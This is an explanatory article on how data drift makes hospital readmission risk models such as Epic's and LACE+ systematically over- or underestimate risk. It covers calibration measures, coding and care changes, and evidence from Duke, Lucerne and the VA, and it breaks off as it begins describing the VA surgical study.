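# Data drift in hospital readmission models: how errors in one direction build up across patient care

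## What a readmission model predicts and how hospitals use it

A hospital readmission model estimates each patient's chance of an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Hospitals fit these models to past records and use the scores to decide who gets extra help after leaving, such as a pharmacist's review, an early clinic visit or a nurse at home. Patients, record-keeping and treatment keep changing after the model is built. Data drift is any change over time in a model's incoming data compared with its training data. Some drift only adds scatter to the scores, but some produces a directional error, which is a consistent over- or underestimate of risk for all patients or for one group. Discharge planners, home nurses and clinics may all act on the same score, so one error can affect several decisions.

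### What counts as a readmission

The usual US definition of a readmission comes from *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, a page by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public insurance for older Americans. A readmission is an unplanned admission, for any diagnosis, to the same or another acute care hospital within 30 days of discharge from the initial stay, called the index admission. Some planned admissions do not count. The Quality Reporting Center (2023), which answers hospitals' questions for CMS, adds that an admission within those 30 days does not become a new index admission for the same measure, except in the measure for bypass surgery.

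Hospitals care about readmissions because Medicare cuts their payments when too many patients come back. Medicare counts readmissions for six conditions and procedures: heart attack, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, heart failure, pneumonia, bypass surgery, and hip or knee replacement. The cut can reach 3% of a hospital's Medicare inpatient payments. It can also exceed what the extra readmissions cost. MedPAC (2018), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives the example of a hospital with two more readmissions than expected, at $10,000 each, for an excess cost of $20,000. If the national readmission rate for the condition is 20%, the formula divides that cost by 0.20, and the penalty comes to $100,000.

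A hospital checking its own model often has to use a narrower definition of readmission than Medicare's, because it can count only the returns in its own records. If a patient is readmitted to a different hospital, the first hospital counts that patient as not readmitted.

### One patient, from admission to day 30

In November 2017, Duke University Health System, which runs three hospitals in North Carolina, switched on the readmission model built into its Epic Systems electronic health record. *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record Embedded Readmissions Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes the arrangement in enough detail to follow a hypothetical patient through it.

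A 76-year-old woman with heart failure arrives through the emergency department on a Monday. The software then recalculates her readmission score, from 0 to 100, every four hours. Epic did not permit the Duke team to publish the model's inputs, but *External validation of EPIC's Risk of Unplanned Readmission model, the LACE+ index and SQLape* (Hwang, Schuepfer and colleagues, 2021), which tested the model at the cantonal hospital in Lucerne, Switzerland, lists all 27. On Monday the score depends mostly on her age, her emergency visits in the past six months, her admissions in the past twelve, and whether she had a previous stay of ten days or more. During the week it depends more on the current stay's length so far, the number of active medication orders, certain drug classes, recent blood results, and orders for scans or electrocardiograms. In Lucerne the model ranked patients by risk less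 accurately on the day of admission than on the day of discharge.

If nobody ordered a blood test, the model treats the result as normal, and if nobody entered a diagnosis, it treats the disease as absent. A patient's score therefore depends on the hospital's testing and recording habits as well as on how ill she is, which matters a good deal for drift.

Duke's doctors and case managers (the staff who organise discharges) see the score as a coloured column in their patient lists. It is green below 14, yellow from 14 and red from 21. The team based these cut-offs on staffing. It estimated that it could arrange preventive help for a quarter of discharges, and in early 2018 the top quarter scored 21 or higher. The software accepted only fixed cut-offs, so a working group met every three months to check whether 21 still marked the top quarter.

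Suppose our patient's score reaches 24 on Thursday. Her doctor and case manager are then supposed to discuss her. A pharmacist reviews her medicines before she leaves, the team books a follow-up visit within seven days, a call centre rings her within 48 hours, and the case manager may refer her for intensive support at home. She leaves on Saturday, and any unplanned return to a Duke hospital within 30 days counts as a readmission. Duke then evaluates the model by comparing her highest score of the stay, 24, with whether she was readmitted.

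All of these uses depend on staff looking at the column. For *Learning from the Adoption of a Readmissions Clinical Decision Support Tool*, Sperber, Gao and colleagues held workshops with Duke case managers, therapists and doctors and heard that use of the score had mostly fallen off since 2017. Many staff did not know it existed. The workshops were small, but one case manager's account suggests that a score can keep shaping care through habit even when few people still read it. She said the red flag had taught her team which patients needed more questions, and after a while they asked those questions without it.

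### Point scores, vendor models and local models

The simplest instrument is a point score, which a clinician can in principle add up by hand. LACE is named for its four inputs: length of stay, acuity of the admission (whether it was urgent), comorbidity (other diseases) and emergency visits in the previous six months. Its successor, LACE+, adds age, sex, the type of hospital, earlier urgent and elective admissions, days spent waiting in hospital without active treatment, and a Canadian measure of case complexity. LACE+ scores range from −15 to 114, and the developers classify those above 90 as high risk. LACE+ predicts death or urgent readmission within 30 days, rather than readmission alone.

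A patient's length of stay is final only when the patient leaves, so a tool meant to guide the discharge has to run before that figure is known. El Morr, Ginsburg and colleagues (2017) reported in *Assessing the Performance of a Modified LACE Index (LACE-rt)* that a Toronto hospital had to modify LACE to run it in real time.

Epic's tool is a vendor model: the company fits it once and supplies it to many hospitals inside the record system. Underneath, it is a logistic regression, the same kind of equation that lies behind LACE+:

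risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₂₇x₂₇))

Each x is an input, such as age or an abnormal blood result, and each b is that input's fitted weight. The intercept b₀ sets the general level of risk. Epic's developers used LASSO, a fitting method that shrinks weak weights to zero and so drops the inputs that add little. Hwang and colleagues report that the training data came from 26 hospitals and more than 275,000 admissions, while Gallagher and colleagues report four hospitals. Either way, a hospital that adopts the model uses weights fitted to other hospitals' patients. One input is a previous order for an electrocardiogram, which practically every inpatient at Duke has, so it does little to distinguish patients there by risk.

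A hospital can also train a machine-learning model on its own records. The model's weights then fit local patients and local coding, but the hospital has to build and maintain the model. Duke considered this and chose Epic's model after weighing quality, ease of use and running costs. An earlier Duke calculation produced scores only after discharge, too late for the ward to act on them. Epic's newer "version 2" tools are meant to let a hospital refit them on its own data, which makes vendor and local models less distinct.

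### Performance measures on 100 patients

In this invented example, 12 of 100 discharged patients return within 30 days, about the rate at Duke's largest hospital. The model flags the 25 patients with the highest scores, and the flag performs much as Duke's did. The last column adds up the predicted risks in each row, so ten patients at 10% each count as one expected readmission.

| | Patients | Returned | Did not return | Expected to return |
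|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 6 | 19 | 7 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 6 | 69 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 12 | 88 | 15 |

Sensitivity is the share of returning patients whom the model flagged, here 6 of 12, or 50%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who returned, 6 of 25, or 24%. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who stayed out of hospital, 69 of 75, or 92%. The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because 88% of all the patients stayed out. At Duke, the positive predictive value of a red score was between 22% and 25%, so roughly three in four red-flagged patients did not come back.

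Unlike these three numbers, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the hospital's cutoff score. It measures discrimination, meaning how well the scores rank patients. Pairing each of the 12 patients who returned with each of the 88 who did not gives 1,056 pairs. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the returning patient had the higher score, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. At 0.70, a typical value for readmission, the model ranks about 739 of the pairs correctly.

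Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates that occur. Its simplest summary is the O:E ratio, observed readmissions divided by expected ones. Here that is 12/15, or 0.80, and a value below 1 means that the model overestimated risk. Multiplying every patient's predicted risk by 0.8 would bring the O:E ratio to exactly 1 but leave the AUROC unchanged, because the patients would still be ranked in the same order. A model can therefore overestimate or underestimate every patient's risk without lowering its AUROC, the measure that hospitals and vendors most often quote.

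The Lucerne study shows this with real patients. Hwang and colleagues ran three models on the same 23,116 people: Epic's, LACE+ (without its Canadian input) and SQLape, a Swiss national tool. The AUROCs were nearly the same, at 0.692, 0.703 and 0.705. The average predicted risks correspond to about 1,930 readmissions for Epic's model, 680 for LACE+ and 710 for SQLape, but 1,181 patients were readmitted. The O:E ratios were therefore roughly 0.61, 1.74 and 1.66. Epic's model overestimated risk in every risk decile, which a hospital choosing between the three by AUROC would not have seen.

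The difference between the two settings explains at least part of that error, since the readmission rate was 16.9% in Epic's training data and 5.1% in Lucerne. The Swiss team also counted only urgent returns to the same hospital, which lowers the observed number of readmissions for all three models. Their result shows how much the two measures can differ, but it cannot show that a model drifted over time.

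Another measure, the calibration slope, describes the spread of the predictions. A slope below 1 means that the predicted risks are too close to 0 or 1 (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*). Duke's slopes were good, between 0.97 and 1.07. But a model with a good slope can still predict risks that are too high or too low overall. Epic's model had a slope of 1.105 in Lucerne but predicted far too many readmissions.

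### How well Epic's model does now

Epic holds about 41% of the US inpatient market for electronic records, so its model's performance matters well beyond Duke. The best current summary is *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, Journal of General Internal Medicine). It pooled five outside studies of the readmission model, covering 145,595 patients, and found an AUROC of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.73). Epic's own figure, from one site, is 0.73 (0.73 to 0.74). The review counts this as underperformance and reports that the intervals do not overlap, although both include 0.73 when rounded to two decimals.

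The gap is small, but the average combines individual results ranging from 0.51 to 0.76. Duke's three hospitals supplied 77% of the patients and scored 0.72 to 0.76, about as well as Epic advertised. The lowest value came from *Electronic health record-based readmission risk model performance* (Drew, Brenneman and colleagues, 2023), which followed 467 patients receiving intravenous antibiotics at home after discharge. Patients who were readmitted had an average score of 17.2 when they left hospital, compared with 16.8 for those who were not. The pooling method limits the weight given to large sites, so unusual groups like this one lower the average out of proportion to their size. A general hospital can probably expect a result in the low 0.7s, and a much lower one in some specialised clinics.

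In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic responded that the studies largely tested first-generation models and that some current ones allow local customisation. The point about versions is fair, since the Duke and Lucerne patients, who make up most of the readmission data, left hospital in 2018 and 2019. But the newer validation that Epic's spokesperson cited concerns its sepsis model, and Patel and colleagues found only one published outside test of any version 2 tool, also for sepsis. It is still unclear whether the newer readmission model does better.

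The lack of calibration data is the larger gap for understanding directional error. Most of the studies did not report calibration, so Patel and colleagues could not pool it, and their results don't show whether the model's scores are too high or too low in American hospitals.

### Three ways the data can change

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of patients or recorded inputs while the risk for given inputs stays the same. This happens, for example, when a hospital starts admitting more 80-year-olds but patients of that age return at the same rate as before. Concept shift is a change in the risk for the same recorded inputs, as when better home nursing lowers the risk of readmission for patients whose records look the same as those of last year's patients. Either kind of shift can change the outcome rate, which is the share of all patients who return.

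In practice, the mix of patients and the risk for a given patient change together. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Patients got older and more of them had had a recent heart attack, so the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, but actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) fell from about 0.73 to about 0.37, while the AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

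## What changes after a model is trained

A readmission score can become inaccurate because patients have changed, or because only their records have. If a hospital's patients are older than before, they are more likely to return. A new laboratory kit, however, can change patients' scores without changing their health. A hospital can rarely tell these cases apart from the scores alone, and several changes usually happen at once. It helps to examine each source of drift separately and ask what changed in the record, which part of the model it affects, and whether patients' actual risk changed.

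### Patients

The simplest change is in the mix of patients. If a hospital's patients get older, the age input rises, as do inputs that go with age, such as earlier admissions and the number of medicines. The real risk of readmission rises too. A model with the right weight for age should follow that rise without being changed, so a pure covariate shift is often fairly harmless. Even so, people can mistake a change in the mix of patients for a change in care. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, cite an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when repeated shifts in the ages of Americans with the disease distorted estimates of how much the death rate had improved. If young adults make up a larger share of cases, the overall death rate will fall even if treatment is no better.

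Insurance is a less obvious source of drift. Older Americans can get Medicare directly from the government (traditional Medicare) or through a private insurer (Medicare Advantage). The private plans' share rose from 19% in 2007 to 54% in 2025, according to a JAMA Network Open study summarised in TechTarget's *Orgs with more MA patients face more readmission penalties*. Healthier people tend to choose the private plans, so the people who stay in traditional Medicare are sicker on average. Their records show some of this extra illness as diagnoses, but mostly omit frailty, a lack of help at home and trouble with everyday tasks.

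The effect on a model depends on which patients' records it uses. A hospital that scores all its inpatients is still scoring the same people, whose risk hasn't changed even though their insurers have. But a model limited to traditional Medicare patients is applied to a group that becomes frailer over the years in ways its inputs don't capture. This is concept shift, and the model will tend to underestimate these patients' risk.

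Medicare's own adjustment for illness seems to miss some patients' frailty. A study of about 3,200 hospitals in fiscal years 2019 to 2022 found that readmission penalties were about $30,700 a year higher at the hospitals with the most Medicare Advantage patients and about $26,900 lower at those with the fewest. Unmeasured frailty would explain this pattern, but the study compared hospitals, and those in areas where Medicare Advantage is popular may also differ in other ways.

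A newly served population can differ from the training data far more than an existing population that is slowly ageing. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) followed an Epic model that predicts missed appointments at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. Evening appointments made up 0.07% of its 2.9 million predictions. The model gave these patients an average risk of 31.7%, but 58.5% of them missed their appointments. At other times of day, it overestimated the rate of missed appointments by 5 to 13 percentage points. Women's health accounted for 42.2% of appointments at the evening clinics, compared with 5.9% at other times.

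A hospital that opens a clinic or takes over a neighbour's ward is in a similar position to Mount Sinai, although the Mount Sinai case involved missed appointments rather than readmissions, and its evening patients were not new to the hospital. The expanding hospital applies weights fitted to one group of people to another group that the training data barely contained. The new patients' risk may be higher or lower than their scores, and it is hard to tell which from the old data.

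### Diagnosis codes

Hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). On 1 October 2015, US hospitals moved from the ninth revision, which has about 13,000 codes, to the tenth, which has about 68,000. A model that searches for the old codes finds none in the new records. Epic's readmission model counts a patient with no recorded diagnosis as not having the disease, and any model with that rule would rate patients as healthier than they are until someone translated the codes.

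Translating between the two sets of codes solves only part of the problem. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, 2025) examined the switch between them in 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019, using MIMIC-IV, a public database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers first merged both sets into the same broad chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system, which should remove much of the difference. They then trained separate models on each of the twelve years and tested each model on all twelve.

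The models generally did best when they were trained and tested on years from the same side of the change in diagnosis codes. Even after the merging, circulatory and endocrine diagnoses made up a smaller part of the record under the new codes, and symptoms and abnormal findings made up a larger part. The link between some chapters and death also changed, although the share of patients who died stayed stable throughout.

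These models predict death in hospital, not readmission, so the size of the break in a readmission model is unknown. The study measured how well the models ranked and classified patients but not how well they were calibrated, so it cannot show whether an outdated model would have scored patients too high or too low. MIMIC-IV hides exact admission dates to protect patients' privacy, so the year the researchers assigned to an admission could be off by one. They acknowledge that this may exaggerate the separation between the two periods. Their main conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with the database's original three-year groups, so the break is probably real.

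An earlier coding change shifted predictions in a clearer direction. Around January 2011, the number of diagnoses that a hospital could list on an electronic Medicare claim rose from about ten to 25. Hospitals began to list conditions they had previously left off for lack of room, so the same patients looked sicker on paper. Medicare's formulas then predicted more readmissions, and the adjusted readmission rate fell even where just as many patients came back. When Christopher Ody and colleagues corrected for the change in a 2019 Health Affairs article, the fall in adjusted rates for conditions subject to Medicare's readmission penalties shrank by 48%.

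Extra codes also change what each code implies about a patient. Suppose 100 of a hospital's patients have kidney disease. The hospital used to code it only for the 40 patients with the most severe disease, 12 of whom (30%) were readmitted within 30 days. It left the code off for the other 60, of whom 12 (20%) were readmitted. Once the form has room for more codes, the hospital codes all 100, and 24 are readmitted. A model that assigns a 30% risk to the code now predicts 30 readmissions, so the group's O:E ratio is 0.80.

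*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes how a more sensitive diagnostic tool can move patients from one disease stage to another without any change in their health or treatment. Each affected stage then contains a different group of patients, so the old risk estimate for that stage no longer fits. Doctors know this effect from cancer care as the Will Rogers phenomenon.

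### Blood tests and other measurements

Clalit Health Services in Israel uses a model to decide which chronically ill patients its nurses should contact first. The model has 48 inputs and predicts whether a patient will go into hospital within a year. Clalit trained it on data from January 2018 to January 2019. One input is the patient's latest value for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood. In March 2023 Clalit switched to a new testing kit for the enzyme throughout the organization, and in mid-2023 its monitoring system detected a shift in the values.

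The shift kept growing for 18 months, probably because the input holds each patient's last result, so an old-kit value stays in the record until the patient has another test. To estimate the effect, the Clalit team ran the model on past data every three months, once with the shifted values and once with corrected ones. By 18 months, the two risk scores would have differed by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one percentage point for about 1%.

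That is a small effect. A patient's risk might have moved from 12% to 12.2%, which would matter only to a patient right at the cutoff for a nurse's list. Noori and colleagues, who report the case, describe it as a sign that small shifts can turn into clinically meaningful errors. Their numbers are more reassuring, since the scores of at least nine in ten patients barely moved, though they add that the same shift in a more important input could have had a larger effect. The result comes from a simulation, using a model that predicts hospitalisation over a year rather than readmission. It gives the size of the changes but not whether scores mostly rose or fell.

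A hospital can also change how often it takes measurements. Noori and colleagues describe an alarm model in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, that predicts failure of the circulation or the lungs. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the model's average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors test the patients they worry about, so the model had learned to treat a recent test as a sign of danger. If a hospital ordered fewer tests to save money, such a model would give lower scores to patients who were just as ill. Epic's readmission model may be open to a similar error because it treats a missing blood test as a normal result.

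Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, argue against responding to drift by leaving testing habits out of the model. They trained models to predict death in intensive care from patients admitted on weekdays, then tested them on weekend patients, for whom staff order tests in a different pattern. Models that ignored the pattern of testing performed worse and were less robust to the move to weekends. The best model jointly predicted survival and the pattern of testing. However, a weekend is a mild and regular change, so it is hard to know whether the advantage would hold after a permanent cut in testing.

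A new record system can disrupt a model more than a new test does, because it may store the same measurement under a different name or in a different format. In an older version of the Boston database, a change of system in 2008 coincided with sudden drops in AUROC for models that predicted death. Zhou and colleagues report that an earlier team eliminated most of the drop by training on the full history and grouping the raw entries into clinical concepts. This suggests that the drop came more from differences in how the two systems stored data than from changes in the patients.

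### Care and payment

Length of stay is an input to both LACE and Epic's model, and hospitals have a lot of control over it. LACE gives four points for a stay of four to six days and three points for a stay of three days, so if a hospital starts to discharge its heart failure patients on day three instead of day four, each of them loses a point. The length-of-stay field doesn't show why the stay was shorter. If better treatment made the shorter stay possible, the patients' real risk may have fallen too. But if the hospital is short of beds, some patients will go home too early, and their risk may rise even though their score has fallen.

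Observation stays affect both the outcome a readmission model predicts and the inputs it uses. US hospitals can keep a patient for a day or two "under observation", which Medicare treats as outpatient care. A patient who comes back and spends a night under observation therefore does not count as readmitted. If a hospital uses observation more often, its readmission rate falls even if just as many patients return. Those patients may later look healthier than they are. Admissions in the past twelve months are an important input to Epic's model, and someone whose last two hospital visits were observation stays may appear to have had no admissions.

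Medicare also has measures, called excess days in acute care, that count time in the emergency department and under observation along with readmissions. CMS (2026) added another of these measures to its hospital reporting program in the rule for fiscal 2027. If a hospital's readmission rate falls while its excess days hold steady, the hospital is probably treating more returning patients in the emergency department or under observation instead of readmitting them.

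Care at home can change both which patients are admitted and how many return. When a hospital treats milder cases at home, the patients it admits are sicker on average. Home nursing after discharge makes patients less likely to return. Hospitals sometimes send a nurse because a patient has a high readmission score, so using the model changes the outcomes it predicts.

The COVID-19 pandemic brought many of these changes together within a few weeks. Butler and colleagues note that the disease had no ICD-10 diagnosis code until April 2020. Before that, hospitals recorded it as pneumonia or as acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. A model that used pneumonia as an input would have applied a weight learned from ordinary pneumonia to the new disease. Once the code existed, hospitals recorded the disease in a different field, which a model trained on earlier data would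 not have used.

Smaller disruptions can have a similar but temporary effect. At Mount Sinai, heat waves, storms and floods raised the rate of missed appointments by about 5.5 percentage points on average, and the attendance model's AUROC fell by as much as 0.084 from its usual 0.646. The weather kept people at home for reasons missing from the model's inputs.

### How admission policy can create a false association

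Observation and home care both affect who gets an inpatient bed, and a model trained only on inpatients can learn a misleading association from that selection. Butler and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model of heart failure readmission. Its developers train it at a specialised hospital with strict admission rules, then move it to a community hospital that admits patients more freely. One of its inputs is severe asthma, which Butler and colleagues assume is unrelated to heart failure in the general population.

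This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the mechanism. Among 10,000 people with heart failure, 1,000 also have severe asthma. The heart failure is severe in 20% of people, whether or not they have severe asthma. After a hospital stay, 30% of those with severe heart failure return, compared with 10% of the others. A strict hospital would admit only people with severe heart failure or severe asthma, while a community hospital would admit all 10,000.

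| | Admitted | Of these, severe heart failure | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict hospital, asthma | 1,000 | 200 | 140 (14%) |
| Strict hospital, no asthma | 1,800 | 1,800 | 540 (30%) |
| Community hospital, asthma | 1,000 | 200 | 140 (14%) |
| Community hospital, no asthma | 9,000 | 1,800 | 1,260 (14%) |

Asthma doesn't protect patients from readmission, but it seems to halve their risk at the strict hospital because of how the hospital admits them. It admitted patients without asthma only if their heart failure was severe, but admitted patients with asthma either way. Statisticians call admission a collider here because two separate causes, asthma and severe heart failure, lead to it. The two causes are linked among admitted patients even though they are unrelated in the general population.

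If the model has no direct measure of heart failure severity, it will apply the same 30% and 14% at the community hospital. Its predictions will then be correct for patients with asthma but more than double the true risk for everyone else.

Butler and colleagues consider asthma too unstable an input to rely on. They also propose reweighting the training data so that the kinds of patients the hospital rarely admits count for more. That requires data on people who were not admitted, or prior knowledge that the two diseases are unrelated. Reweighting alone would fail in the invented hospital because it admitted nobody with mild heart failure and no asthma, so the data contain no such patients to give extra weight. Dropping asthma from the model would remove the false association, but the model would still predict the strict hospital's overall readmission rate of about 24% at a hospital where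 only 14% of patients return.

This example concerns a move between hospitals, not a change over time, and it rests on assumptions about causes, not patient data. But Butler and colleagues apply the same reasoning to different periods, and a single hospital that relaxed its admission rules after training a model could have the same problem. Drift monitoring would probably detect a change in the asthma field, since people with asthma make up about 36% of admissions at the strict hospital in the table and 10% at the community hospital. But that drop alone would not show that the link between asthma and readmission was false.

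### What Medicare counts

The definition of the outcome can change too. Medicare's readmission penalties long covered only patients in traditional Medicare. In August 2025, HealthLeaders reported that CMS was going ahead with plans to add Medicare Advantage patients to the calculations. CMS planned to start with fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, so the newest penalties are probably the first to include these patients.

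This year, 2,334 hospitals lose money because of high readmissions (Scheetz, 2026, *CMS penalizes 2,334 hospitals for high readmissions*). Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions*, reports that they make up about 80% of hospitals, up from 78% the year before, and calls the trend worrying. It may be worrying, but if the two years cover different groups of patients, the rise is weak evidence that care got worse.

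Medicare's other hospital measures are changing in the same way. The American College of Cardiology's *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026) explains that the measures of mortality and excess days will add Medicare Advantage patients and cover a shorter, two-year period. A shorter period lets a measure reflect recent changes sooner, but it also includes fewer cases, so a small hospital's result may vary more from year to year. The added patients should offset some of that variation.

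CMS is also adding sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to the conditions in the readmission program. Under the original proposal, as described by PolicyRisk, hospitals would get an early look at their results in fiscal 2028 and the measure would count from fiscal 2029. The final rule adopted the measure but allowed an additional year before it affects payment, according to the American Hospital Association. Sepsis is hard to track over time because its definition has changed. The current criteria, known as Sepsis-3, are based on failing organs, while the previous ones were based on signs of inflammation, according to Butler and colleagues. A model trained on patients who met the old criteria therefore learned from a different group than the one the current criteria identify.

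None of these rules changes a patient's chance of readmission or the scores a hospital's own model produces. Problems start when the hospital uses the model for the new purpose. Suppose it fitted the model to traditional Medicare patients and now uses it to find Medicare Advantage patients who might add to its penalty. The Medicare Advantage patients are healthier in ways their records don't show, so the model will tend to overestimate their risk.

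A hospital that counts only the returns in its own records can also change its definition of readmission unintentionally. When it joins a larger network and the record systems connect, it begins to count patients who returned to one of the other hospitals. Observed readmissions and the O:E ratio rise immediately. A model that seemed to overestimate risk may then look well calibrated, although neither the patients nor their scores have changed.

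## How a change in the data becomes an error in one direction

A fitted model's intercept and weights stay fixed while patients, codes and care keep changing. Fitting a logistic regression sets the intercept so that the predicted readmissions in the training data add up to the number that occurred. The scores are too high for some patients and too low for others, but these errors balance, so the O:E ratio starts at 1. The fit doesn't guarantee that balance for later patients. If fewer of them return, the model predicts too many readmissions every month until someone adjusts it.

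Chance errors mostly cancel as the number of patients grows, but errors in one direction add up. Suppose a model predicts that 9.3% of patients will be readmitted, but the true rate is now 7.3%. Among 100 patients, it predicts about nine readmissions and about seven occur, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. Among 10,000 patients, it predicts 930 and about 730 occur, while chance typically moves the count by only about 26.

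### The intercept and the weights

The logistic equation behind LACE+ and Epic's model is easier to follow with a single input, x:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bx

Here p is the risk of readmission, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. A risk of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one patient who returns for every four who do not. The intercept, b₀ in the full equation, is now a, and b is the weight of x. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the odds, changing the intercept multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor.

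Now suppose that logit(p) = a′ + b′x describes today's patients, but the hospital still uses the old a and b. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the error in each patient's log-odds:

error = (a − a′) + (b − b′)x

If only the intercept has changed, the second term is zero and the error is the same for every patient. The predicted odds are then all too high or all too low by the same factor. The scores keep the same order, so the AUROC barely changes.

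If the weight has changed, the error depends on x. Let x be a patient's admissions in the past year minus the average, so the average patient has x = 0. If earlier admissions have become a weaker sign of risk, the old b is too large. Patients with more admissions than average get scores that are too high, and patients with fewer get scores that are too low. These errors can cancel in the total and leave the O:E ratio near 1, even though both groups' scores are wrong. With a yes-or-no input, such as a diagnosis of heart failure, a changed weight makes the score wrong only for patients who have the diagnosis.

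A pure covariate shift changes x but leaves a and b correct, so it often does little harm. A concept shift changes a, b or both.

### A fall from 9.3% to 7.3%

The readmission rate for surgical patients at US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals fell from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023, as Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) report in *Emerging algorithmic bias*. A model fitted when the rate was 9.3% that still predicted 9.3% on average in 2023 would overestimate the rate by 2 percentage points.

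The observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio is 7.3 / 9.3, or about 0.78. The average odds were 0.093 / 0.907 = 0.1025 and are now 0.073 / 0.927 = 0.0787, so the model overstates the odds by a factor of about 1.30. A patient with a score of 20% has predicted odds of 0.25. Dividing by 1.30 gives corrected odds of 0.192, which is a risk of 0.192 / 1.192, or about 16%.

This calculation assumes that every patient's log-odds shift by the same amount and that the weights and the mix of patients stay the same. It also estimates the shift from the average rates, which slightly underestimates it when patients' risks differ widely. For a model that separates patients about as well as the VA one, the factor would be nearer 1.35, and a score of 20% would still correspond to an actual risk of about 16%.

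The table below compares this error with a hypothetical error in the weights, in which the true differences between patients' log-odds have shrunk to 70% of what the model assumes. A score of 10% is still correct under the error in the weights.

| Score | True risk if only the intercept changed | True risk if the weights shrank |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 16.1% | 16.4% |
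| 40% | 33.9% | 28.0% |

At a score of 20%, the two errors are almost the same size, so a hospital that follows up only patients near that score could not tell which error it had. It could tell by following up patients with low scores, because a patient with a score of 5% has a true risk below 5% under one error and above 5% under the other.

### Which causes push scores up or down

Most of the changes in hospitals' patients, records and care have a usual direction.

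| Cause | What goes wrong in the equation | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer patients return, though their records look the same | a is too high | Overestimate |
| Staff record more diagnoses for the same patients | x rises but risk does not | Overestimate |
| Records of earlier stays at other hospitals are missing | x is too low | Underestimate |
| Patients are sicker in ways the record omits | a is too low | Underestimate |
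| An input becomes a weaker sign of risk | b is too large | High scores too high, low scores too low |

These directions hold if the cause appeared or grew after training. If a hospital's records always lacked patients' earlier stays at other hospitals, the model's training data had the same gap, so the gap adds little new error.

Missing outside records also lower the number of readmissions a hospital counts, so its O:E ratio falls and the model appears to overestimate risk even if just as many patients return. If a hospital is missing records of both earlier stays and later returns, its risk scores could be too low for the true number of readmissions while its O:E ratio looks normal.

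Several causes can also act on the same patients at once. Better treatment may lower their risk while fuller coding raises their scores, and the two overestimates then add together. If the sickest patients become frailer in ways that aren't recorded, the model underestimates their risk, but fuller coding may hide some of that underestimate.

### Overestimates in older models

Long-term studies of other outcomes mostly found overestimation. Van Calster and colleagues describe models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Researchers trained the models on VA hospital admissions from 2003 and followed them to 2012. Over that time, the share of patients who developed the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and every model increasingly overestimated risk, while the AUROC stayed around 0.75.

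If the models had kept predicting 7.7% on average, the fall would have given an O:E ratio of about 0.81. But the patients were getting older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer. These changes would normally raise the predictions, so the actual ratio may have been lower.

The fitting method made some difference. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a Vanderbilt University thesis, compared seven methods for predicting kidney injury and death within 30 days of admission at VA hospitals. All seven continued to rank patients well, but their calibration worsened, and they overestimated risk more as the outcomes became rarer. Random forests and neural networks drifted less than regressions. In the kidney-injury models, the methods' performance diverged when the links between inputs and outcome changed. A method that works on a new mix of patients may therefore still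 fail when those links change.

EuroSCORE, the heart-surgery model, increasingly overestimated the risk of death between 2001 and 2011. Its average prediction rose while the actual death rate fell. The average predicted odds of death were about 1.4 times the actual odds at the start of the period and 2.9 times at the end. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* attributes the original model's overestimates to better care around the time of surgery.

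*Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers 15 years of a complete national series, found that hospital deaths among patients in their eighties halved, to 4.4%, while their average EuroSCORE stayed high. It attributes the fall partly to better care, but says it is also possible that patients were fitter for their age by the end of the period. If so, the age input was still accurate, but being 80 no longer carried the same risk.

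### The Veterans Affairs study

The VA surgical study provides the most direct long-term evidence on a readmission model. Davis and colleagues studied 1,739,666 operations on about 1.04 million patients from 2013 to 2023. About 60% of the operations were outpatient procedures, and 91% were on men. They trained models on operations from 2013 to predict death, pneumonia and unplanned readmission, using inputs based on the American College of Surgeons' surgical risk calculator. They then applied the unchanged models to every later operation and measured performance each quarter from 2014 to 2023.

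Unlike Epic's model, the readmission model uses only information from before the operation and counts returns within 30 days of the operation rather than within 30 days of discharge.

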